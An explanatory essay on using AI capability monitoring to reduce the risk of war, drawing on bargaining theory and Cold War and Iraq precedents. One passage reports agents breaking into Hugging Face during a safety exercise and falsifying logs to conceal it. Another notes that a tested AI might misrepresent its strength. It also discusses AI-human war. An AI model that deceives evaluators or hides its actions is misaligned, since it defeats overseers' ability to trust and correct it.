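# Monitoring AI capabilities to reduce the risk of conflict

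## What does it mean to monitor AI capabilities to prevent conflict?

Capability monitoring means repeatedly and systematically measuring what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and at what scale they can run, and reporting the results to the people who make security decisions. Developers and governments already test AI systems for particular dangers, such as the ability to design new pathogens. Some researchers have suggested that such measurements could also be used to make war less likely.

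A government that expects to win a war has less reason to settle a dispute peacefully, and sometimes that expectation is wrong. If two rivals each put their own chance of winning at 70 per cent, at least one of them is mistaken, and they may find out which only by fighting. If both see the same evidence about their strength beforehand, their estimates should move closer together, and they are less likely to fight because one of them overestimated its chances. Advanced AI makes such mistakes easier to make. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe it as a technology that "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they warn that two states could go to war, each believing its chances are good.

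### Capability, power and intention

A *capability* is something an AI system can do when someone uses it well. *Power* is a side's chance of winning if a conflict became a fight. Scholars of war call this chance *p*. If one side's *p* is 0.6, the other's is 0.4. *Intention* is what a side means to do with its strength or, for an AI system, what its goals incline it to do. Monitoring measures capability. Inferring power from capability takes much more reasoning, and intention may stay hidden altogether.

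The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, appeared in spring 2026, people in industry and government saw an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, financial institutions and healthcare programs. Even if officials in Beijing had complete test results for Mythos, and knew exactly which kinds of system it could break into and how often it succeeded, they would still not know p. That would also depend on whether the US armed forces could use the model and had people who knew how, how many copies they could run at once, how well China had repaired its own networks, and how much a few days of broken networks would matter in the war in question (over Taiwan, say). The officials also couldn't learn from the results what Washington wanted the model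 for, because the same skill at finding a hole in a hospital's software can be used to fix the hole or to break in.

People with experience of military organisations tend to stress adoption, the step from having a technology to using it. For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures on behalf of the developer OpenAI, and often heard that adoption would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast who cannot open his jaw. The same paper points out that a country with a great advantage in computing power may get little help from it in a crisis if that power is scattered and its adversary has tied computing more closely to military and intelligence work. So the side with the weaker model could, in principle, have the higher p.

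Monitoring AI capabilities is separate from reassuring rivals about intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at how US policymakers could persuade rivals that the United States would not use advanced AI to trample them, and says that raising rivals' confidence on this point might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. This approach tries to make the gap in capability less frightening without changing its size. Monitoring is meant to measure the gap accurately, and it does not address the fear of bad intentions.

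### The vocabulary of testing

*Frontier models* are the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. A *capability evaluation* is any test that measures how well an AI system performs a defined kind of task. Many evaluations use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. An evaluator can also give a model access to a practice network and record how far it gets.

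A test's result depends partly on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full ability through tools, prompts, further training or more computing time. Recent models can reason at length before they answer, and Pruet and colleagues note that many tasks that are impossible for a model at low effort become possible with enough computing power. A tester with little computing power may therefore report that a model cannot do something that a user with more could get it to do.

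*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which most AI runs, but a cluster of a few GPUs can run the finished model. A state that can run one copy of a good hacking model would get the same test score as a state that can run a million copies, but the second state would be more dangerous. Monitoring therefore has to cover how many copies of a model a state can run, as well as what the model can do. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million GPUs devoted to AI, and that these could produce in a day several times the text of all the books ever written.

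*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model that it has not released. Tests of public products miss it, so a government that relied on them would judge its rival by an older model than the one the rival's laboratories are using. Neither of the leading countries, the United States and China, closes this gap by law. In China, most binding duties fall on companies that offer an AI service to the public, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed such a role for independent evaluators, but US regulation does not require it.

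### Two kinds of conflict

The proposal applies to two kinds of war. The first is a war between states that compete over AI, chiefly the United States and China. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave its nuclear deterrent open to attack. Others, including the political scientist James Fearon, expect countermeasures to work, according to Rendall and colleagues. Rival planners who disagree on this question could reach very different estimates of p from the same test results.

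The other is a war between humans and AI systems that have goals of their own. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, examines this case in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (*AI and Society*, published online July 2025). He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, while much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain with us. Goldstein argues that the AI side would not need a government. A single agent, a swarm of identical copies or a very large AI-run corporation might be enough, provided it could sustain large-scale violence for some purpose.

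No AI system has fought such a war, and experts disagree about whether one ever will. There is some evidence, however, that AI agents can co-operate in large numbers. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that in 2026 nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to conceal it by falsifying logs. The break-in fell far short of sustained violence.

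Goldstein recommends monitoring as one of several ways to prevent a war between humans and AI systems. He relies on the bargaining model of war, in which fighting breaks out when the two sides disagree about their chances of winning or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. He wants better benchmarks for the abilities that matter in military conflict, and wargames that involve AI systems.

Work on the rivalry between the United States and China has led to similar proposals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, counts shared approaches to testing for dangerous new capabilities among the most valuable possible outcomes of talks between the two countries. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call for a modest exchange of technical best practice. A column in Jewish World Review argues that trust is unrealistic but "mutual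 visibility" is achievable, and cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan's view that without it each side will assume the other is racing recklessly. These proposals don't go as far as Goldstein's, because two governments can agree on how to test a model without sharing the scores that would bring their estimates of p together. The official dialogue that the two governments have now agreed on may go a little further, since it will cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

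Monitoring would also work differently in the two cases. Between states, each government can test its own systems and wants to learn about the other's, and AI is only one of the things that determine p, alongside ships, missiles and allies. Between humans and AI systems, the AI's capabilities make up most of one side's strength, and the system being tested is itself a party to the dispute, so it might have reasons to appear weaker or stronger than it is.

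### Monitoring and limits

Monitoring gives governments information about AI capabilities without limiting AI development, so a government that learns its rival has pulled ahead remains free to build something better. Monitoring and limits are easily confused because many people who want one also want the other. Goldstein recommends better measurement to address disagreement about p today, and a cap on the growth of AI capabilities to address the fear that p will shift later and undo whatever the two sides have agreed.

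*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows what a limit could involve. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation in Berkeley that wants to halt development towards AI much smarter than humans. The draft agreement would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so some models already in use exceed the limit. To enforce it, member countries would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and ban concentrations of more than 16 H100s (a high-end Nvidia GPU) or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

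A limit on AI capabilities needs monitoring because neither side would hold back on the other's word alone. A state that slows down by itself risks falling behind, so Barnett argues that almost any sustained restraint implies international verification, meaning checks that the other party is keeping the agreement.

However, these inspectors would mostly check compute. They could confirm that nobody had trained a model above the threshold without knowing what existing models could do. Tests of ability are needed to choose the threshold. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous capability levels, and as methods improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. Without capability monitoring, negotiators would be guessing whenever they set or revised the threshold.

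Monitoring, by contrast, does not require a limit on capabilities. One precedent is the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which aimed to reduce risk through transparency and co-operation without limiting either side's arsenal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concedes that it may be too early for AI arms control, and proposes such measures for military AI research in the meantime. They are probably easier to ask for than limits. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap".

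The distinction between monitoring and limits is clear enough in theory, but a government that proposes monitoring may have to work hard to show that it is not preparing limits. Barnett writes that the infrastructure for slowing or steering AI development is largely the same as the infrastructure for halting it, and Scher and colleagues plan to reach their halt in stages, starting from the world as it is. An official who already suspects a trap could reasonably wonder whether an invitation to share test results was the first stage.

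### How fast capabilities are moving

In August 2026, Barnett saw no clear sign that the rapid growth in AI capabilities was slowing. He cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 each year. Rendall and colleagues write that many people now expect AI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks within a decade, and that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building AI.

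The width of Barnett's range matters to anyone who wants a fixed limit. Suppose reaching some level of capability takes 10²⁴ operations today, exactly the ceiling in the draft agreement, and research on better methods continues without restriction. At the slow end of the range, the same level would take about 3 × 10²³ operations a year from now, still well inside the band that inspectors would monitor. At the fast end, it would take less than 2 × 10²², only just above the band's lower limit.

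## How could better estimates of power prevent a war?

Better estimates of power can prevent a war if the two sides would settle once they agreed on who was likely to win. Much of the theory behind this idea goes back to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon pointed out that both sides know before a war begins that it will destroy lives and wealth. However the war ends, they could have agreed on the same outcome beforehand and kept what the fighting destroyed. He argued that explaining a war between rational states therefore requires identifying what stopped them from making that deal.

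### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the war destroys a share d of the prize, and the winner takes what is left. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses this version of the bargaining model, and Goldstein follows Powell.

War is worth p(1 − d) to A, which is its chance of winning multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive. A will accept any settlement that gives it at least that much. B wins with chance 1 − p, so war is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, and B will insist on keeping at least that share. The most B will concede is therefore 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), or p(1 − d) + d. The *bargaining range*, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. Its width is d, the share of the prize that a war would destroy.

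If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side, and both do better with any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose A holds only 0.3. A would rather fight than accept that, but B would rather hand over another 0.1 than fight, because it would keep 0.6 instead of an expected 0.4. Powell shows that B will always choose to buy A off, however much it has to concede, as long as both know p and war destroys something. A gets the same from the settlement as it would expect from war, so B gains everything that war would have destroyed.

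The model assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that their leaders don't enjoy gambling with it. Fearon thinks both assumptions are reasonable. When a prize is hard to divide, states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on another issue. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon also doubts that many leaders have preferred gambling on all or nothing at even odds to taking a guaranteed half, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception.

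### How much disagreement blocks a deal

So far, both sides have used the same p. Now let A put its own chance of winning at pA, while B puts A's chance at pB. A will accept no less than pA(1 − d), and B will concede no more than pB(1 − d) + d. They cannot make a deal if A's minimum is higher than B's maximum:

pA(1 − d) > pB(1 − d) + d

Subtracting pB(1 − d) from both sides and dividing by 1 − d gives:

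pA − pB > d/(1 − d)

If d is 0.2, the limit is 0.25. Suppose A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is only 40 per cent. A demands at least 0.56 and B will concede at most 0.52, so no deal is possible. If new information lowers A's estimate to 60 per cent, A will accept as little as 0.48, and any share for A between 0.48 and 0.52 will satisfy both.

The two sides in this example still disagree by 20 percentage points after the new information arrives, but narrowing the original gap by a little over five points would have been enough to allow a deal. Neither side needs to know the true p. If both put A's chance of winning at 90 per cent when it is really 50 per cent, they can still make a deal, although A will get more than its strength justifies. A gap can block a deal even when one side expects to lose. If A puts its chance at 90 per cent and B puts it at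 60 per cent, B thinks it will probably lose but still won't concede as much as A demands.

The size of the gap that the sides can tolerate depends on how destructive they expect the war to be.

| Share of the prize that war destroys (d) | Largest gap between estimates that still allows a deal |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |

Monitoring can be less precise when a war would be more destructive. If a war would destroy half of what two governments are fighting over, they can still agree to split it evenly even if each is certain it would win. If it would destroy only a twentieth, their estimates of one side's chance of winning have to be within about five percentage points of each other. That is hard to achieve when forecasting a war, especially one that involves new technology. So monitoring is least likely to be precise enough when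 leaders expect a quick victory with little destruction, for example because they think a cyberattack could disable the other side's forces before they could respond.

Fearon measures each side's costs of war against the value it places on winning, so the same destruction counts for less when there is more to win. If two governments came to believe that the lead in AI would settle their rivalry for good, even a small disagreement about p, the probability that one side would win, might be enough to start a war that both expected to be terrible.

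### An opponent of unknown strength

Fearon considers three reasons why two governments might disagree about p. Leaders may get carried away and believe their own speeches about their soldiers' courage. Their analysts may judge a complicated situation differently. Or each side may have private information, meaning it knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Fearon argues that two perfectly rational people with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so he counts only private information as a fully rational explanation. It is also the cause of disagreement that monitoring can do the most to reduce.

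To see how private information can lead to war, suppose B knows how good its military AI is and A doesn't. B wins a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong. War again destroys 0.2 of the prize. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights. The numbers are invented, but *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) describes a game of this kind as the standard model.

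War is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to a weak B and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to a strong one. A can avoid war by offering 0.48, which B will accept whatever its strength, and keep 0.52. Or A can offer 0.24, which only a weak B will accept. If B is weak, A keeps 0.76. If B is strong, it fights, and A has a 0.4 chance of winning what is left after the war, which is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Let q be the chance, in A's view, that B is strong. The low offer is worth 0.76(1 − q) + 0.32q to A, or 0.76 − 0.44q. This is more than 0.52 when q is below 0.24/0.44, so A gambles if it thinks B is less than about 55 per cent likely to be strong.

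Suppose A estimates a 40 per cent chance that B is strong, and opponents like B do turn out to be strong 40 per cent of the time. The low offer is worth 0.584 to A, so A makes it, and the risk of war is 40 per cent. A takes this risk knowingly, because it would save so much if B turned out to be weak.

Now suppose A can see the result of a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether B is strong or weak. Suppose also that there are 100 such disputes, with B strong in 40 and weak in 60.

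- The test gives a result of "strong" in 32 of the 40 cases where B is strong, and wrongly in 12 of the 60 where B is weak. Of these 44 opponents, 73 per cent really are strong. That is above 55 per cent, so A makes the generous offer and there is no war.
- The test gives a result of "weak" in the other 56 cases. Only 8 of these opponents, or 14 per cent, are strong. A makes the low offer, and those 8 fight.

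The risk of war falls from 40 per cent to 8 per cent. But if A had begun by thinking B was probably strong, the same test could have raised the risk.

A less accurate test might have achieved nothing. If it were right only 60 per cent of the time, a result of "strong" would raise A's estimate that B is strong to 50 per cent, and A would still make the low offer. With these numbers, a test has to be right more than about 64 per cent of the time to change A's offer. It has to be more accurate still when war is less destructive. If war destroyed only 0.05 of the prize, A would make the low offer unless it thought B was at least 85 per cent likely to be strong. Even the test that is right 80 per cent of the time would then leave the risk of war at 40 per cent, because a result of "strong" would raise A's estimate to only 73 per cent.

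When war destroys 0.2 of the prize, the 80 per cent test raises A's average return from 0.584 to about 0.62. A strong B gains nothing, because it gets 0.48 whether it fights or settles. A weak B gains on average, but only because the test sometimes wrongly identifies it as strong and A then offers more than it needs to. A perfect test would remove the risk of war and give A all the benefit, so B would have no reason to help A build one unless it got something in return. A would get all the benefit partly because it makes the only offer and so has all the bargaining power. In a more equal negotiation, B might expect a share of what avoiding war saves.

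Even with a good test, some of the remaining strong opponents would fight. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If so, a monitoring regime could prevent many wars without anyone being able to identify even one of them.

### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

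In the example, a strong B can't avoid the war just by telling A that it is strong. A weak B would say the same thing, since its share would double, from 0.24 to 0.48, if A believed it. A therefore has no reason to believe the claim. Fearon proves more generally that if B loses nothing by making announcements, and A doesn't choose its demands at random, then A will make the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war will stay the same.

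He gives an example from July 1914, when Germany was backing Austria's plans to crush Serbia. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Russian warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin because a Russia that planned to back down would also have had good reason to issue it.

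States can also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Their estimates of Japan's chances thus differed by nearly 0.5. In Powell's version of the model, a gap of 0.5 leaves room for a deal only if the war would destroy at least a third of what is at stake. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, most historians who have studied the case carefully think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to.

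Japan couldn't have corrected Russia's estimate of Japanese power by talking. The Russians wouldn't have believed its claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made it less likely to win. AI could create the same difficulty. A government that wanted to prove that its model could break into a rival's command network might have to show how, and the rival would then fix the vulnerability.

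States can make their claims more believable by mobilising troops, building weapons or signing alliances. These actions are informative if a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to take them. But Fearon points out that this can mean deliberately running a risk of war, and mobilising an army to show resolve may cause the war it was meant to prevent. A test could provide the same information more safely, if a weak state found it hard to fake a good result. Goldstein expects bluffing to have a larger effect than usual in conflicts between humans and AI systems, because what the AI systems can do is so uncertain.

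### Can two rational sides both be optimistic?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". He attributed much of this disagreement to moods and to nations' habit of avoiding unpleasant facts. Political scientists later tried to show that the same disagreement could arise between rational governments with private information, but some of them came to doubt it, because seeing that the other side is willing to fight should make each side less confident.

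*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that an opponent's willingness to fight should make a country less confident of winning. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens. Alice might think a four is good enough to play, since it beats three of the six possible rolls and loses to only two. But Bob will reason the same way and refuse to play with a three or less, so if he agrees to play, Alice's four can at best tie. She should therefore wait for a five. Bob will also wait for a five, so a five can at best tie too. That leaves only sixes, but two sixes would tie and both players would lose the fee, so they never play.

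Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for states that begin with the same general beliefs and differ only in their private information. They assume that war happens only if both sides choose it, and that both know when it is about to happen. Across all the situations in which two such states would fight, their average chances of winning must add up to 1, and so must their average shares of a settlement. For both to prefer war, each side's average chance of winning would have to exceed its average share by at least its cost of fighting. The two chances together would then have to exceed the two shares together by at least the total cost of war, which is impossible because both sums are 1.

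If this result applied to real crises, monitoring would be less useful to rational governments, because a rival's willingness to fight would already suggest that it was strong. But Slantchev and Tarar object to the assumption that either side can stop a war by choosing to negotiate, because real states usually can't impose peace on an opponent that would do better by fighting. They prefer the one-offer model, in which war happens only when both sides are optimistic, meaning A is confident enough to make the low offer and B is strong enough to refuse it.

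Fey and Ramsay reply that once B refuses, A knows that B is strong and is no longer optimistic. If the two had a hotline, A would call and offer 0.48, and only the rules of the game prevent this. Slantchev and Tarar respond that if B could have any of three levels of strength, a refusal might rule out only the weakest, and A might still prefer to gamble on a middling offer. They add that if A could always call before B was able to attack, A would never have to concede anything. It could keep B talking forever, while B was left with a division of the prize that it would rather fight than accept.

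For the purpose of preventing wars, much of this disagreement is about terminology. Fey and Ramsay accept that war can occur when a refused offer leads straight to fighting, but they deny that mutual optimism is the cause. A test that showed A beforehand that B was strong would prevent this war under either description. In practice, it matters more how much time leaders have after a refusal. If they have time to reconsider, they may learn from the refusal what a test would have shown them. Monitoring is more useful when a crisis moves too fast for that, because leaders then need the information before they make their offers.

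*Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) argues that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (Debs, 2024) presents a model in which two rational sides can both be hopeful because each is unsure of the other's capabilities and resolve. The stronger side makes a harsh offer, hoping that its enemy will collapse in the first battle. The weaker side refuses, hoping to survive that battle and then find its enemy unwilling to fight a long war. Debs uses the model to explain the war between Japan and the United States from 1941 to 1945.

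The reasoning that stops Alice and Bob from playing is harder to apply here, because an opponent may be willing to fight either because it is strong or because it doesn't much mind the losses. Capability monitoring could help the stronger side judge whether its enemy would survive the first battle, but the weaker side would learn very little from it about how long the stronger side would keep fighting.

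Uncertainty about resolve can cause a war by itself. Fearon shows that even if A and B agree exactly on p, A may demand too much because it doesn't know how much B wants to avoid a war. This is the same gamble as in the one-offer example, and measuring B's AI perfectly would not remove it. Agreeing on p today may also not prevent a war if one side expects to be much weaker later.

Powell adds that some wars are hard to explain by missing information. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, even though the two sides usually understand each other's strength quite well after a few years of fighting. He also thinks the standard models give a strange account of how the Second World War began in Europe, because they imply that Britain would have satisfied Hitler if it had known what he wanted. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions while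 they were unsure of his aims, and the British became less willing to concede as those aims became clearer. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, told the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

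## Has knowing a rival's strength prevented conflict before?

The historical record gives the theory limited support. Statistical research suggests that countries have had fewer serious clashes when one could photograph the other from orbit. Individual crises are harder to interpret. In 1961, photographs corrected a huge American mistake about Soviet missiles, but under the bargaining model, that kind of mistake would not be expected to cause a war. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq before UN inspectors had finished their work there.

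Wars that never happened leave little evidence. When a new weapon favours one side, both governments usually notice and adjust their demands, so the weapon affects the deals they make more than how often they fight. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, give this as a reason why researchers have found so little connection between military technology and war. They studied reconnaissance satellites because they expected the effect on conflict to be easier to see there.

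### Spy satellites and serious disputes

Early and Gartzke studied pairs of states between 1950 and 2010, recording whether either state had reconnaissance satellites and whether the two had a militarised dispute (a threat, display or use of force) with high casualties. Such disputes were less likely when either the potential attacker or its target had satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did. The reduction was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but significance doesn't measure the size of an effect. They add in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that the finding holds after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

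They attribute the effect mainly to satellites making surprise attacks harder. An army that has to mass its tanks in view of a satellite loses much of the advantage of striking first, and a government that can see no tanks massing has less reason to strike first itself. Satellites also differ from most spying because they keep working after the target finds out. If a spy steals the plan of a fortress and his government reveals what it knows, the enemy will repair the weak wall, so his government is tempted to keep the secret and use it in an attack. A country can't easily hide its missile bases from a satellite, even when it knows the satellite is there, so both sides can take the images into account when they bargain.

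If satellites prevent conflict mostly by preventing surprise attacks, their effect is weaker evidence that monitoring AI capabilities would also prevent it. A test can show that a rival's model is good at breaking into networks, but not that the rival is about to use it.

The countries that acquired satellites were also unusual. The first three to launch photographic spy satellites, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, all had nuclear weapons by then. Statistical controls for power can remove only part of this difference, and a state that can afford satellites may be dangerous to attack for many reasons.

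Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a hard test of the theory. In January 2022, with Russian troops gathering at the border, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority, a political science publication, that Russia could not surprise Ukraine and that the size of the invasion it would need "could give Putin pause". They also warned that satellites could not help work out his motives. Russia invaded the next month. Early and Gartzke later wrote for 360info that a generally effective deterrent can still fail sometimes, and that many observers had thought the build-up was a bluff.

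Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine illustrates the gap between capability and power, though one war can't refute a statistical tendency. Pictures of the Russian columns were freely available online, yet Russian leaders seem to have expected to take Kyiv within days, and many Western officials expected the same. The pictures gave a fair idea of how many tanks Russia had, but not of how poorly it would supply them or how hard the Ukrainians would fight.

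### When uncertainty makes states cautious

If uncertainty about a rival's strength causes wars, disputes should be more common where strength is hardest to judge. *Information, Power, and War* (Reed, 2003) tests this idea with a bargaining game and data on disputes. In the game, a challenger makes a demand without knowing the least that the defender would accept. Reed finds that this uncertainty is greatest, and military conflict more likely, when the two states are about equally strong.

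His result fits the bargaining model, but it relies on the balance of power as a proxy for governments' uncertainty, which nobody can measure directly. Near-equal states might also fight for other reasons, for example because the leading state wants to stop the other from overtaking it.

In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, Bas and Schub (2016) object that the relative strength of two states is an imprecise and theoretically inappropriate measure of uncertainty, so they built a new measure that covers all the states in a system. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) explains that including third parties makes sense because governments know that other countries may join a war. Bas and Schub found nearly the opposite of what Reed did. States were less likely to fight when the outcome of a war was more uncertain, apparently because uncertainty made them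 careful.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if they concern different kinds of uncertainty. Reed's challenger lacks knowledge that the defender has. Bas and Schub study the uncertainty that no government can escape because war itself is unpredictable. Suppose A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 20 or 80 per cent, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize.

- If neither side knows which it is, both work with 50 per cent, and any settlement that gives A between 0.40 and 0.60 will satisfy them.
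- If only A learns that its chance is 80 per cent, it demands at least 0.64. B still thinks 50 per cent and will concede at most 0.60, so they can't agree.
- If both learn it, any share for A between 0.64 and 0.84 will do.

B can't reliably infer from A's demand that A is strong, because a weak A would have reason to make the same demand. In this example, peace is safest when both sides know the truth or neither does. A monitoring system that informed only one government could be worse than none. If Bas and Schub are right about caution, even a system that informed both might reassure a government that had been too unsure of victory to risk a war.

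The same two researchers tested mutual optimism more directly in another 2016 paper, *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*, by studying secret alliances. A government with a secret ally is stronger than its rival realises. If the rival also has a secret ally, both have good private reasons for confidence. The researchers found that conflict was more likely when secret alliances gave states this kind of private information, as the bargaining model predicts.

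However, governments choose which alliances to hide. *The logic of secret alliances* (2025) argues that secrecy is attractive when an alliance would reveal how its members are aligned. Governments that want to hide this may already be closer to war than others, in which case the secrecy and the conflict could have a common cause.

### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first missile able to reach another continent. Two months later it used the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many such missiles the Soviet Union would build, but they had little evidence. U-2 spy planes flew over the country only about two dozen times in four years and photographed a fraction of it. The flights stopped in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down one of the planes.

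Analysts made up for the missing information by working out how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if the leadership wanted as many as possible. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

| Date of US estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
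| August 1960 | 50, 150 or 200 by mid-1961, depending on the agency |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

In 1961 the Soviet Union had about four R-7s at its operational base. The R-7 was huge and took hours to prepare for launch, and the Soviet leadership had decided to build very few and wait for a better missile. The August 1960 estimates also followed the interests of the agencies that made them. The Air Force, which wanted more American missiles, expected 200 Soviet ones, while the Army and Navy expected 50.

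Satellite photographs settled the argument about Soviet missile bases. *Satellites, Spy*, an encyclopedia article, says that the first 12 attempts in the Corona satellite programme failed to reach orbit or return film, and that the first success came in August 1960. The first successful film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Over the next year, analysts checked Corona photographs of the places where they had suspected missile bases and found that most of the bases weren't there.

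The correction had less effect on American policy than one might expect. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles. In early 1961 he sped up the Polaris submarine and Minuteman missile programmes, and he didn't reverse the decision when the September estimate arrived. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen.

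The US discovery that the Soviet missile force was small affected what the two governments said to each other. Khrushchev had been threatening to end Western rights in Berlin, and a large missile force would have made the threat more frightening. On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defence, said in a speech that American forces could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by attacking first. Moscow could now tell that the US knew how small the Soviet force was. Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline for a Berlin settlement four days earlier, so the speech did not prompt that step.

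The bargaining model suggests that the American overestimate of Soviet missile numbers was unlikely to cause a war through overconfidence. War is likely when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to well over 100 percent. Here they would have added up to less than 100 percent, because the Americans thought they were weaker than they were and Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had. The mistake probably led to an arms race and let Khrushchev bargain more aggressively than his forces justified.

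Once the United States corrected its overestimate of Soviet missiles, Khrushchev could no longer rely on that mistake, so he had more reason to find a quick way of threatening the United States with the missiles he had. In 1962, a year after the correction, he sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, and the two countries came closer to nuclear war than they had during the years of the mistake. Historians disagree about how much weight to give this motive beside his wish to protect Cuba, but many think it mattered.

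### Iraq, 2002–03

Iraq's case is different because inspectors were inside the country. In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to prove that it had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and inspectors returned that month after four years away. By mid-March they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites.

UN inspectors in Iraq found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. They found fewer than 20 empty chemical warheads and a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that could fly further than the 150 kilometres the UN allowed. Iraq began to destroy these missiles under supervision and had destroyed about 70 when the inspectors left. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the chemical, biological and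 missile inspections, said he needed months to finish. The US-led invasion began on 20 March.

Searches that found no weapons didn't sway American officials, partly because someone already convinced that Iraq was hiding weapons could conclude that it was hiding them well. Iraq had deceived inspectors for years after the Gulf War of 1991, and hid its biological weapons programme until 1995. It said it had destroyed its remaining anthrax in 1991 but couldn't prove how much.

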